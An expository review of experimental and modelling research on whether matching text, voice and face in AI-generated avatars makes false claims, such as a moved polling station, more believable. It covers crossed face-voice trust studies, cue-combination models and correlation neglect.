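# Whether agreement between text, voice and face makes AI-generated deception more persuasive

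## What it means for text, voice and face to agree

AI systems can now produce text, a voice and a face that match one another, and many people worry that the match itself makes falsehoods easier to believe. Suppose someone wants to convince a town's voters, falsely, that their polling station has moved. Some voters get the claim as a text message, others as a phone message in a synthetic voice, and others as a short video of a synthetic election official whose lips, tone and expression suit the words. If more people in the video group go to the wrong building, the match between face and voice may be the reason, but the video also differs from the text message in many other ways.

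Such a video no longer takes much skill to make. In many talking-face systems, one program writes or speaks a reply, and another then animates a face to match, using only the text or sound it receives. *JAVIS* (Ahn, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversational system that produces speech and facial motion from a single internal representation, so the expression can draw on the conversation as well as the sound. It starts answering a spoken question in about 1.3 seconds. Some of its training data consists of synthetic clips in which the portrait matches the speaker's gender and age group. *Hallo-Live* (2026) presents a related system that turns text into a talking portrait, generating picture and speech together in real time.

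### Belief, persuasion and discernment

A modality, or channel, is a form in which a message arrives. A cue is a single feature within a channel that a person can use to judge the speaker, such as the pitch of the voice, a smile, or the street address in the polling-station claim.

A voter who decides whether the official seems trustworthy, or whether the claim is true, makes a credibility judgment. Persuasion is a measured change in belief, attitude or behaviour that a message causes. Credibility and persuasion don't always go together. A voter may believe the clip is a genuine recording but still look up the address and go to the usual place. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg, Berinsky and colleagues (2020) distinguish between the belief that an event in a political video took place and the video's effect on the viewer's attitudes. To measure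 persuasion, researchers need a comparison. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ask people to mark their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI model, and compare the change with that of people who only turned over information cards.

Akbulut and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, define deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. They treat it as a special case of manipulation, which is persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Intent matters for blame, but it matters less in an experiment on voters, because a false belief about where to vote can send them to the wrong place whether or not anyone intended it. Here, deception therefore means causing a false belief, intentionally or not. That belief can be about the facts, such as where to vote, or about the speaker,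 such as whether a human official is talking. A video may create one of these false beliefs without creating the other.

Discernment is how well people tell true from false, or real from fabricated, and it is easy to confuse with how much they believe. For example, a viewer judging ten real speeches and ten fabricated ones might accept nine of the real ones and three of the fabricated ones, getting sixteen of the twenty right. If a change in presentation leads the viewer to accept one more of each, the viewer believes fourteen speeches instead of twelve but still gets sixteen right, so belief has increased without any change in discernment. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) measure discernment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* by scoring how accurately people sort real speeches from fabrications. Accuracy alone does not show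 whether people have become more trusting.

### Four kinds of agreement

*Assessing the Role of the 'Unity Assumption' on Multisensory Integration* (Chen and Spence, 2017) reviews the factors that make a sight and a sound seem to belong together, including occurring at the same time and matching in meaning, as when a picture of a dog comes with a bark. For a speaker with a face, it helps to distinguish four kinds of agreement.

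Agreement in timing means the sound occurs at the same time as the matching lip movements. Engineers can measure it with software, and researchers can disrupt it by shifting the sound by any number of milliseconds they choose.

Agreement in apparent source means that the face and voice could belong to one person. Chen and Spence describe experiments that break this agreement by pairing a woman's face with a man's voice. *Voice over*, a gallery study, used the gender of face and voice, together with first-person pronouns, to strengthen the impression of a single speaker. Realism also matters, because a photographic face with a robotic voice suggests one human source and one mechanical one, however closely the two are synchronized.

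Tone of voice and facial expression agree emotionally when they convey the same feeling to a similar degree. *Unity Assumption in Audiovisual Emotion Perception* treats intensity as part of the match, so a mildly irritated voice may not seem to belong to a furious face, although both are angry.

Agreement in meaning is between a speaker's words and behaviour. In *How verbal-nonverbal consistency shapes the truth*, ten Brinke and Weisbuch (2020) call it communicative coherence, the degree to which verbal and nonverbal information are consistent. A person who says "chop" while making a twisting motion with one hand lacks it. So does a person who says cheerful words with an angry face and voice, even though the face and voice express the same emotion.

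Text, voice and face can agree in one respect without agreeing in others. In a well-acted dubbed film, the emotion and meaning fit, but the lips are out of sync with the sound. Software can also put a man's cloned voice on a woman's face in perfect sync. An experiment that delays the sound is therefore mainly evidence about timing, and applying its results to robotic voices or insincere smiles requires further argument.

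### Why comparing text with video is not enough

Many experiments resemble the polling-station case. Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* compared political misinformation presented as text, audio and deepfake video, meaning AI-generated footage of people saying or doing things they didn't. According to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*, Wittenberg and colleagues gave people either an original video or its transcript. These are sensible ways to test whether video as a whole has a larger effect than text. They cannot show that agreement causes any difference, because three explanations would fit the same result.

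A video could be more persuasive than a phone message for three reasons. First, the video adds a channel. A face gives viewers something to look at and more cues to judge by, and might raise belief even if it fitted the voice poorly. Second, the voice in the video may be warmer or clearer than the voice in the phone message. Third, the face and voice may agree, which could make them more persuasive than the same face and voice would be if they fitted poorly.

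Suppose that belief in the claim, on a scale from 1 to 9, averages 4.0 after the text message and 5.5 after the video. The gap is a sum of unknown parts:

voice + face + fit = 1.5

The parts might be 0.5, 1.0 and 0, in which case fit has no effect. They might also be 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.8, 1.2 and −0.5 if the face and voice go badly together and the video succeeds anyway. All three sets add up to 1.5, so the measured gap can't show which is right. The phone-message group helps a little because it gives an estimate for the voice, but the difference between phone and video still combines the effects of the face and the fit.

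A newer avatar may have a better voice or picture than an older one, as well as closer agreement between text, voice and face. Ahn and colleagues asked raters to score synchronisation, naturalness of motion and appropriateness of expression separately, and used software to score the speech and the picture. All of these can change when a developer replaces one system with another, so even if the newer avatar were more persuasive, the comparison would not show which of them mattered.

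Groh and colleagues make a much fuller comparison. In one experiment they show the same speeches in seven forms, including a transcript, sound alone, silent video, and video with sound and subtitles. They can therefore measure what a voice adds with and without a picture, and what a picture adds with and without a voice. But they do not vary how well a given face and voice fit together. If picture and sound together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, the extra effect could come from how well they fit, or from something almost any pairing of face and voice would do, such as holding the viewer's attention.

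Which systems pose a risk depends on what makes the deception more persuasive. If adding a face is enough, a clumsy avatar is already a concern and better lip movement changes little. If voice quality is the cause, ordinary phone calls deserve as much attention as video. A system that generates face and voice jointly poses a risk beyond that of its parts only if agreement has an effect of its own.

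### Crossing faces with voices

A study can isolate agreement by keeping the number of channels constant and combining their contents in every possible way. Vives, Frances and Baus did this with first impressions in *Automating weighing of faces and voices based on cue saliency* (2023). They recorded men saying "hola", had 53 people rate how trustworthy each voice sounded, and kept voices at least one standard deviation above or below the average. They chose faces by the same rule. Participants then saw a face for half a second while hearing a voice, and in two of the experiments rated the trustworthiness of the whole person from 1 to 9. Every participant encountered all four combinations: both cues trustworthy, both untrustworthy, and the two mixed pairs.

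In an example with invented ratings, an untrustworthy face with an untrustworthy voice gets 4.0. Making only the face trustworthy adds 1.0, and making only the voice trustworthy adds 0.5.

| | Untrustworthy voice | Trustworthy voice |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy face | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Trustworthy face | 5.0 | 5.5 predicted by addition; 6.0 observed |

If the effects of the two cues simply add up, the pair with both a trustworthy face and a trustworthy voice should be rated 4.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 5.5. An observed rating of 6.0 is 0.5 higher, and that difference is the agreement effect. Comparing the face's effect with each voice gives the same figure, since the trustworthy face raises the rating by 1.0 with the untrustworthy voice (5.0 − 4.0) and by 1.5 with the trustworthy one (6.0 − 4.5). The pair with both cues would have the highest rating in the table even at 5.5, so ranking highest is not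 by itself evidence of an agreement effect.

Statisticians call the remainder an interaction, and papers usually report it as a regression coefficient. Vives and colleagues code a trustworthy cue as 1 and an untrustworthy one as −1. With that coding, the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the agreement effect, so the 0.5 points in the table would appear as 0.125. Formal models of how people combine signals are relevant to whether the separate effects should be expected to add. An interaction generally takes many more participants to detect than the effect of a face or a voice alone.

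The rating scale can also create or hide an interaction. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) explain how this happens near the end of a scale. If the lowest pair scored 5.0, the face added 3.0 and the voice added 2.0, addition would predict 10 on a scale that stops at 9, and the shortfall would look like a negative agreement effect. The problem can also arise in the middle of the scale. Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, pointed out that when raters judge people described by two adjectives, an interaction may come from how they combine the information or only from how they use the numbers. The 0.5 interaction in the table above would vanish if the step from 5.0 to 6.0 reflected no more actual trust than the step from 4.0 to 4.5. A reversal is safer evidence, because if a trustworthy face raised ratings beside one voice and lowered them beside the other, no rescaling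 that kept the ratings in order could remove the interaction.

### Changing only the fit

The other design keeps the content of each channel the same and changes only the relation between them. In one of their experiments, ten Brinke and Weisbuch took 24 videos of people describing someone they claimed to like, and made a second version of each with the sound delayed by 600 milliseconds. Half the participants saw the original of a given video and half saw the delayed version, and they rated on a six-point scale whether the speaker was lying or telling the truth. The words, tone and facial expressions were the same in both versions, so a more honest face or a better voice could not explain a difference in ratings.

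The same logic applies to whether a voice and a face seem to belong to the same person. A researcher can take a man and a woman, pair each face with its own voice, and then swap the voices. Each face and each voice appears once in the matching set and once in the mismatching set, so their separate effects cancel when the two sets are compared.

The drawback of this control is that a mismatch has effects of its own. Viewers of a delayed video may notice a technical fault, get annoyed, or suspect tampering. The method also doesn't fully match the concept, because ten Brinke and Weisbuch define coherence by meaning, while a delay disturbs timing.

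A more general limit is that a difference between matching and mismatching clips shows that fit matters, but not whether agreement raised belief, mismatch lowered it, or both. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, a 2026 review of reaction-time experiments with matching and conflicting signals, notes that separating a gain from a cost takes a neutral condition. Suppose matching clips are rated 4.2 and mismatching clips 3.8. If neutral clips are rated 4.2, the whole difference is a cost of mismatch. If they are rated 4.0, half is a gain from agreement and half is a cost of mismatch. The crossed design can't separate the two either. Starting from the table's 4.0, its other ratings of 5.0, 4.5 and 6.0 would also result if the face added 1.25, the voice added 0.75, and each mixed pair lost 0.25 because its cues clash, with no bonus for agreement.

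Finding a neutral condition is hard. In *Cross-Modal Stimulus Conflict*, Donohue, Appelbaum and colleagues (2013) had people identify a spoken colour word while a written one appeared, or the other way round. The second word could be the same, a competing answer, or a colour that was not among the possible answers, and on some trials there was no second word. Either of the last two conditions could serve as a baseline, but they may lead to different conclusions, because even an irrelevant word may distract. The choice is harder still for a talking face, because removing the face takes away a channel and freezing it looks odd.

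In everyday life, though, people's lips move in time with their words and their voices are their own. An unaltered recording is therefore much closer to the ordinary case than to one with unusually high agreement, and belief falls when the sound lags because the delay disrupts something viewers normally take for granted. That fall gives no reason to expect voters to trust the synthetic election official, even if its text, voice and face agree perfectly, more than a real official making the same claim on an ordinary video call.

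## How people combine several signals into one judgment

If a trustworthy face adds 1.0 to a rating and a trustworthy voice adds 0.5, the two together may not add exactly 1.5. The total depends on how people combine signals, and the main models of that process predict different totals.

### Weighting by reliability

Suppose a voter is judging how trustworthy the synthetic election official is, on a scale from 1 to 9. The face suggests 7 and the voice suggests 5. Both impressions are uncertain, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1 point for the face and 2 points for the voice. In the simplest model the voter averages the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. Each weight is proportional to the inverse of the variance, which is the SD squared, so the face gets 1/1 = 1 and the voice gets 1/4 = 0.25. Dividing both by their total of 1.25 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined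 judgment is

0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6

The weighted average of the two impressions has an SD of the square root of 1/1.25, or 0.89. If the errors in the two impressions are independent, no other weighting gives a smaller SD. This average is a little more precise than the impression from the face alone, so even a vague second signal helps.

The weights in this example are invented, though researchers have estimated how much real faces and voices count in first impressions. Reliability is easier to measure when people are locating things in space. In an experiment with brief flashes and noises, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) estimated a standard deviation of about 2.1 degrees for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing (*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*). With those values, vision would get about 95% of the weight. This is why a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the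 puppet's moving mouth.

The combined SD depends only on the two variances. If the voice had suggested 7, matching the face, the combined result would be 7.0. If the voice had suggested 1, it would be 5.8. The SD would be 0.89 in both cases, so the voter should be equally confident whether the face and voice agree or differ by six points.

Agreement does not raise the rating either. Raising the face's score by one point raises the combined judgment by 0.8 whatever the voice is like, so the interaction would be zero in a crossed experiment such as the one by Vives and colleagues. A voter's initial expectation of an average official can be included as a third estimate with its own weight, and the effects still add. In the basic model, then, adding a voice can change the judgment and make it more precise, but how well the voice fits the face makes no difference.

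### Judging whether signals share a source

Averaging two signals only makes sense if they are about the same thing. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* gives the example of a hunter who sees a branch move and hears a chirp. Combining the two signals can help the hunter locate the bird if it caused both, but will spoil the shot if the wind moved the branch.

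Körding and colleagues built this problem into their model. The perceiver first works out how likely it is that the two signals share a source. Call the starting probability of a shared source p. Let L1 be the likelihood of receiving these two signals from one source, and L2 the likelihood of receiving them from two unrelated sources. Bayes' rule then gives

P(one source) = p × L1 / [p × L1 + (1 − p) × L2]

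When a flash and a sound seem far apart, L1 is small, because one source could only have produced them if the eyes or ears had made a large error. The perceiver then mixes two estimates of where the sound came from:

final estimate = P × (fused estimate) + (1 − P) × (separate estimate)

The fused estimate weights each signal by its reliability, and the separate estimate ignores the flash. The perceiver averages the two, weighting the fused estimate by P, the probability that the signals share one source. This means the perceiver need not decide firmly whether there is one source or two. If P is 0.3, the fused estimate contributes 30% of the answer.

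The table applies the formulas to a flash that seems to be straight ahead and a sound that seems to be off to one side, using the values that Körding and colleagues fitted to their participants. Besides the two SDs, these values include a starting probability of 0.28 that a flash and a noise share a source, and a mild expectation that things will be near the centre.

| Apparent position of the sound | Probability of one source | Estimate ignoring the flash | Final estimate |
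|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 31% | 6.4° | 4.6° |
| 20° | 14% | 12.8° | 11.2° |
| 30° | 3% | 19.2° | 18.8° |

At 10 degrees the flash shifts the perceived location of the sound more than a quarter of the way to the centre, and at 30 degrees it barely shifts it. Even if the sound seemed to come from exactly where the flash was, the probability of one source would rise only from 28% to 39%, because hearing is so imprecise that a sound from somewhere else could easily seem to come from the same place. Agreement between signals is strong evidence of a common source only when signals from separate sources would be unlikely to agree by chance.

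The experiment had 19 participants. On each trial they saw a flash, heard a noise burst, or got both at once, each lasting 35 milliseconds and coming from one of five positions between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right. They then pressed a key to report where each had been. The causal inference model, with four adjustable numbers, explained 97% of the variance in the responses, against 56% for a model in which people always fuse the two signals. A model in which people never fuse them fitted much better than constant fusion but worse than causal inference. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of this field, describes the same gradual change from combining signals to separating them as the gap between them grows. Chen and Spence report that people with a stronger prior belief in a common source combine the signals more, and that this belief is stable for a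 given person in a given task.

Körding and colleagues then applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people also said whether the flash and the sound had one cause or two. When people perceived two causes, they placed the sound further from the flash than it really was. The model reproduces this result without assuming that the flash repels the sound. For any given actual positions of the flash and sound, people perceive two causes mainly on trials where an error in hearing has already shifted the perceived sound away from the flash. Studies of talking faces have the same problem if they compare viewers who noticed a mismatch with viewers who didn't. The two groups may have had different impressions of the voice from the start, so noticing the mismatch may not be what caused a difference in their trust.

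These experiments did not study trust, but the model suggests how agreement could affect it. Suppose the voter is judging how trustworthy the voice is, and would rate it 5 on its own and 6.6 when fused with the face. If poor lip movements leave the voter only 30% sure that face and voice belong together, the rating is 0.3 × 6.6 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.5. If better lip movements raise that to 90%, the rating becomes 6.4. The better fit alone accounts for the increase, since neither the face nor the voice has become more trustworthy.

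The same improvement in lip movements can also lower the voice's rating. If the face had suggested 3 instead of 7, the fused estimate would be 3.4, and the voice's rating would fall from 4.5 to 3.6. Agreement about source lets the face influence the judgment of the voice, and whether that helps a deceiver depends on the face. Agreement in timing or apparent source raises the probability that face and voice belong together, whereas the trustworthiness of each is part of what the voter then combines. Körding and colleagues expected the starting probability p to vary outside the laboratory with context and with delays between the signals, so a lag in the sound would probably enter the model through p.

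#### When a face changes what people hear

In the McGurk effect, a common example of how strongly the brain combines face and voice, people who hear "baba" while watching a face say "gaga" often perceive "dada", a sound that was in neither the audio nor the video. Most experiments on the effect asked participants what they heard, which doesn't always show whether they combined the two signals. Someone who answers "ba" may have combined them, or may have noticed that the lips were wrong and reported the sound alone.

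In *Perception of incongruent audiovisual English consonants*, Lalonde and Werner (2019) recorded an actress speaking 23 English consonants with three vowels, then paired every spoken consonant with every filmed one, keeping the sound and lips synchronised. Nine adults each completed 7,935 trials, typing the syllable they perceived or entering a code for a mismatch. The main results come from eight of them, because one hadn't followed the instructions.

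Participants reported a mismatch for 59% of the mismatched pairs and about 4% of the matched ones. For the mismatched pairs, they reported the spoken syllable 34% of the time, the syllable on the lips 1% of the time, and other syllables, including blends like the McGurk "dada", 6% of the time. Blends were therefore uncommon across the full range of consonants, and people usually did not merge conflicting sounds and lip movements.

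Participants reported a mismatch more than three times as often when the two consonants looked different on the lips. The sounds "p", "b" and "m" look almost the same, so viewers easily mistake a face saying one for a face saying another. With the sound off, participants identified only 38% of consonants. An animated face can therefore make many errors in its lip movements while the voice and face still seem to belong to one person. Software that detects smaller errors may be measuring differences that viewers can't see.

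The 59% figure probably overstates how often a casual viewer would notice a mismatch. Lalonde and Werner had told participants that some pairs wouldn't match, and each trial was a single syllable in a quiet booth. Even so, two of the eight participants reported far fewer mismatches than the rest. The results still support including a judgment about source in models of speech. Lalonde and Werner describe an earlier study in which Magnotti and Beauchamp compared two models that differed only in whether they included that judgment. The models were equally good at predicting what people heard when face and voice matched, but the one with the judgment was much better when they didn't.

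### Adding up evidence

So far the voter has been estimating a quantity, the official's trustworthiness. Deciding whether a claim is true is different, because two pieces of evidence that each favour the claim should together favour it more strongly than either does alone. Averaging can't produce this increase, because two pieces of evidence that are each rated seven still average seven.

The standard method for combining signals uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a voter is told that their polling station has moved, and that an honest-sounding voice and an honest-looking face are each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each signal then multiplies the odds by 3. A voter who starts at odds of 1 to 1 (50%) reaches 3 to 1 (75%) after the voice and 9 to 1 (90%) after the face. This multiplication is right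 only if, once we know whether the claim is true, the voice gives no further information about the face.

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each favourable signal adds the same amount to the voter's log odds (the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1), whatever the voter's starting odds and whatever the other signal is. An unfavourable signal of the same strength subtracts that amount, and agreement between the signals adds nothing beyond their separate effects.

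Equally strong signals for and against a claim can shift a percentage by very different amounts. A voter who finds the claim unlikely might start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Two favourable signals raise this to 69%, two unfavourable ones lower it to 3%, and one of each leaves it at 20%.

| Starting belief 20% | Unfavourable voice | Favourable voice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable face | 3% | 20% |
| Favourable face | 20% | 69% |

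In log odds, the four cells are −3.6, −1.4, −1.4 and 0.8, so switching either signal from unfavourable to favourable adds 2.2 whether or not the other is favourable. In percentages, the effects don't add up in this way. A favourable face alone adds 17 points to the 3% in the first cell, and so does a favourable voice alone. Adding both effects would give 37% in the last cell, but the actual figure is 69%, an apparent agreement effect of about 32 points. A researcher who found these percentages in an experiment might well conclude that a matching face and voice are especially persuasive.

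The size and even the sign of this apparent effect depend on people's starting belief. If they start at 50%, the cells are 10%, 50%, 50% and 90%, and the effects of the two signals add exactly. If they start at 80%, the cells are 31%, 80%, 80% and 97%. Adding the two effects would give an impossible 129%, so the signals seem to weaken each other by 32 points. An experiment could therefore find that agreement strengthens persuasion when most people doubt the claims, and the opposite when most people already accept them, even if participants reason the same way in both cases.

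A percentage scale can create an interaction, as can the rating scales that Rohrer and Arslan warn about, but that doesn't make the percentage result false. If a video raises a doubtful voter's belief from 20% to 69%, the voter is much more likely to go to the wrong building, and that change may be what matters for estimating harm. But the result can't show that the fit between text, voice and face caused the increase. To test that, researchers need to measure belief before the message and check whether the interaction remains in log odds. They also need to allow for mechanisms that none of these models includes, such as processing fluency, which is how easy a message feels to take in.

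### When one source produces both signals

Multiplying by 3 twice assumed that the face and the voice were independent evidence. They may not be if one generator made both. Suppose an operator sets a system to "sincere", and that single setting produces both a steady voice and an open expression. A voter who has heard the voice then learns nothing more from the face, so the second signal should multiply the odds by 1, and the voter's estimate should stay at 75%. The signals can also be partly dependent. If, given the voice, the face is 1.5 times as likely under a true claim as under a false one, the odds become 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

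Even 75% may be too high. The factor of 3 was justified only because the sincere voice was more common with true claims than with false ones. An operator who can choose "sincere" for any message can choose it just as easily for a lie. The voice is no evidence either way in messages from such operators, so the voter should stay at 50%.

The weighted average's combined SD of 0.89 also assumes that the errors in face and voice are unrelated. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of 0.5, because whatever makes the face misleading tends to make the voice misleading too. With SDs of 1 for the face and 2 for the voice, the best weight for the voice is then zero. A voter who still uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 believes the SD is 0.89, but it is actually about 1.06, slightly worse than using the face alone.

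The phrase "common source" can mislead here. In the experiment by Körding and colleagues, a flash and a noise from one place are worth combining because the eyes and ears make separate errors about the same event, and their model assumes that those errors are independent. With a deceptive speaker, the error is in what the speaker presents, and the face and voice both convey the same false impression, so looking harder at the face won't correct what is wrong with the voice. A viewer may therefore be right that face and voice come from one speaker and wrong to treat them as two pieces of evidence about honesty. Human speakers also present some of this problem, since one person controls both. The problem is more complete in a system such as the one by Ahn and colleagues, where one representation drives both.

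#### Do people notice the dependence?

Treating related signals as if they were independent is called correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by paying participants to estimate accurately how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group received the four estimates directly. The other received A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, who had averaged it with B's, C's and D's respectively.

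In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew that each of the last three figures was the average of 12 and another computer's estimate, so they could recover the originals. For example, 10.5 is the average of 12 and 9. Someone who simply averaged the four figures on the screen would get 9.88, which is too high because computer A's estimate of 12 is also part of the other three figures. Both groups had the same information, so any systematic difference between their guesses came from how they dealt with this overlap.

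Enke and Zimmermann scored each guess from 0, for the rational answer, to 1, for ignoring the overlap completely. The median score was 0.68 in the group whose signals overlapped and 0.05 in the group whose signals didn't, with 47 people in each group. Tripling the possible earnings hardly changed the medians (0.65 and 0.02), and people did not improve over the ten rounds. Scores varied a good deal from person to person. When the researchers divided participants statistically into two types, about 17% reasoned almost correctly, while the other 83% had an average score of 0.79.

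Participants also made the error in a market where they traded with one another based on these signals and learned the true value after each round. The median scores there were 0.69 and 0.04. In a 2013 version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann tested newspaper articles instead of numbers from imaginary computers. They asked people to estimate German economic growth from two articles reporting forecasts by different research institutes. The forecasts overlapped, and many participants double-counted even though they could see the overlap.

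Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main reason people neglect the overlap between signals. According to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, most participants had the skills to find the right answer, but many approached the problem incorrectly once it became moderately complex. Directing their attention to the overlap and the original signals had a large effect on their beliefs. In a simpler version of the task, the median neglect score was 0.00, though scores varied widely.

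People do not always neglect correlation. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants watched the outcomes of two lotteries and then put a value on one of them. They knew whether the payoffs were independent, moved together or moved in opposite directions. The experimenters found no evidence of the kind of neglect they were looking for, though when payoffs moved in opposite directions, people's valuations did not fit Bayesian reasoning.

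#### Several reports from one source

Ordinary news makes it easier to see whether people discount repetition. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had people read made-up articles about the Japanese economy and rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that it would keep improving. The baseline group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. Two other groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. In one of these groups, each optimistic article cited a different expert, while in the other all four cited the same expert.

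Citing four independent experts raised agreement by 15 points over the baseline, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The 2-point difference wasn't statistically significant. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, since participants could pick out the names they had read. Each experiment had 240 participants, 80 in each group, which is enough to rule out that people give much less weight to a repeated expert, but not that they give slightly less.

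Readers may assume that journalists check their sources, and so reasonably conclude that an expert whom four of them quote is probably a good one. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax proposal. All the favourable essays contained the same six facts. The gains were 12 points for independent sources and 11 for a single source. They concede that readers could still have thought that each student chose the source that seemed most convincing.

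In another experiment, participants first said whether they would find articles more believable if they had separate sources or shared one. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose a shared source, and a third saw no difference. Among those who chose separate sources, independent experts raised agreement by 20 points and a single repeated expert raised it by 14. That 6-point gap was not significant either, but the comparison involved fewer than 80 people, so it may have missed some discounting of the repeated expert.

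A final experiment, which used articles about a bear on a school campus, gave a very different result. The sources were students who said they had or hadn't seen the bear. Four witnesses raised belief by 23 points, while four articles about one witness raised it by only 4. People evidently can discount repetition when they see that all the reports come from the same witness.

The false polling-station claim is similar to the bear example. The station has either moved or it hasn't, and a voter who gets the news in a text, a phone message and a video may realise that all three come from one official. But Yousif and colleagues used written articles, and Enke and Zimmermann used numbers and newspaper reports, so neither set of experiments shows whether people count a sincere face and a sincere voice in the same video as separate evidence. Viewers know that both belong to one speaker, so they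 might discount the second, as with the lone witness. The most important connection, though, is that the operator chose how the speaker should look and sound, and viewers can't tell this from the video.

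## How faces and voices combine in first impressions of trustworthiness

Most of the evidence on how people combine a stranger's face and voice when judging trustworthiness comes from studies that pair photographs with very short recordings and ask for a quick rating. In these studies, a trustworthy-looking face and a trustworthy-sounding voice each raise the rating, and in most of them the combined effect is roughly the sum of the two separate effects.

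### Cues that people can't ignore

Vives and colleagues ran four experiments that each paired a face with a spoken "hola" for half a second. Participants rated only the voice in the first experiment, only the face in the second, and the whole person in the other two. The first three experiments used artificial faces from an algorithm that makes a given face look more or less trustworthy, so the researchers could set each face to match or oppose its voice. For example, they paired a voice 1.25 standard deviations below average with a face either 1.25 below or 1.25 above. The last experiment used photographs of real men.

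| What people rated | Faces | Participants | Effect of voice | Effect of face | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | Artificial | 26 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Face only | Artificial | 25 | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Whole person | Artificial | 39 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Whole person | Real | 42 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The researchers coded faces and voices so that each coefficient is half the difference in rating points between trustworthy and untrustworthy versions. Replacing an untrustworthy voice with a trustworthy one therefore raised the rating of a person with an artificial face by 0.9 points on the nine-point scale. All eight face and voice effects were statistically significant.

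People asked to rate only the voice still rated it about a quarter of a point higher when the face looked trustworthy. People asked to rate only the face were worse at ignoring the other cue, and the voice affected their ratings more than the face did.

None of the interactions was significant. Multiplying the estimates by four gives agreement effects of −0.04, −0.08, 0.00 and 0.08 rating points. With real faces, a trustworthy face raised ratings by 0.88 points and a trustworthy voice by 0.48, both much larger than the agreement effect of 0.08.

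One channel can change how people perceive the other without any agreement effect. In *Facial Impressions Are Not Set in Stone*, Masi and Brambilla (2025) studied people's mental pictures of faces using reverse correlation, which typically builds an image from many choices between faces blurred by random noise. Hearing a voice that clashed with the impression given by a face changed how positive or negative the resulting image looked to independent judges. But if a pleasant voice improves every face by the same amount, the effects of voice and face still just add together. The second row of the table shows this pattern, with a sizeable effect of the voice on ratings of the face and an interaction close to zero.

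### Why the voice counted more with artificial faces

The voice had over three times the effect of the face when the faces were artificial, but only about half the effect when they were real. Vives and colleagues argue that the voices stood out in the first case because the artificial faces looked much alike, whereas the real faces differed more from one another and so had more influence.

To test this, they asked nine new people to rate how similar the real faces were to one another, and did the same for the voices. On a scale from 1 to 9, the faces averaged 3.1 and the voices 4.5, so the faces were more distinct. The voice also had less effect on trials where the face was more distinctive than the voice (p = 0.04), though distinctiveness did not change the effect of the face. This support is fairly weak because only nine people gave similarity ratings, and they rated only the stimuli from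 the last experiment. The claim that the artificial faces were too similar to have much effect therefore rests on how those faces were made.

Vives and colleagues offer another explanation. People may find artificial faces hard to judge in half a second, or may discount them because no real person stands behind them, and rely on the real voice instead. Switching to photographs made the faces more varied and more real, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. Testing artificial faces as varied as the photographs would help. Those faces should influence judgments as much as real ones if distinctiveness is the reason, but less than the voice if people discount artificial faces.

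If viewers discount a face they recognise as artificial, a crude avatar for a synthetic election official adds little to a good voice, and a photorealistic one adds more because it doesn't look artificial. Distinctiveness would matter less outside the laboratory, since a voter who watches one clip doesn't have 47 others to compare it with.

Other studies also find that the relative influence of face and voice varies. In *Beyond Face Value* (2025), 150 participants rated trust in pairs of faces and voices, and voices influenced the ratings more than faces did. *Multimodal Cues to Change Your Mind* (Masi, Mattavelli and colleagues, 2026) examined how a face or voice changes an impression that people have already formed. Voices changed impressions more than faces did in one experiment, but the difference disappeared in another that controlled for attractiveness.

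### Other tests of whether the effects add

Mileva, Tompkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Audiovisual Integration in Social Evaluation*, used longer speech and a different way of choosing faces. Twenty speakers recorded the sentence "I wouldn't do that if I were you", which could be advice or a threat. For each of 20 other people, the researchers collected 20 photographs and kept the ones raters scored highest and lowest on the trait being studied. The trustworthy and untrustworthy faces were therefore different photographs of the same people.

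They first tested dominance, using software to make a higher-pitched and a lower-pitched version of each recording. Sixty-four participants rated the dominance of face-voice pairs from 1 to 9. The lower-pitched voice raised the average rating from 4.0 to 5.1 when paired with a less dominant face and from 4.6 to 5.8 when paired with a more dominant one. These gains of 1.1 and 1.2 points are almost identical, and the interaction between face and voice was far from significant. In a further experiment, 80 people saw a face and heard a voice but were asked to judge the dominance of only one of them. The one they were meant to ignore still affected their ratings, though much less than the one they were judging, and its effect was similar whether the one they were judging seemed more or less dominant.

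Changing the pitch made no difference to how trustworthy the voices sounded, so for trustworthiness Mileva and colleagues divided the recordings into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half. Forty people rated the pairs:

| | Less trustworthy voice | More trustworthy voice |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy face | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| More trustworthy face | 6.0 | 6.2 |

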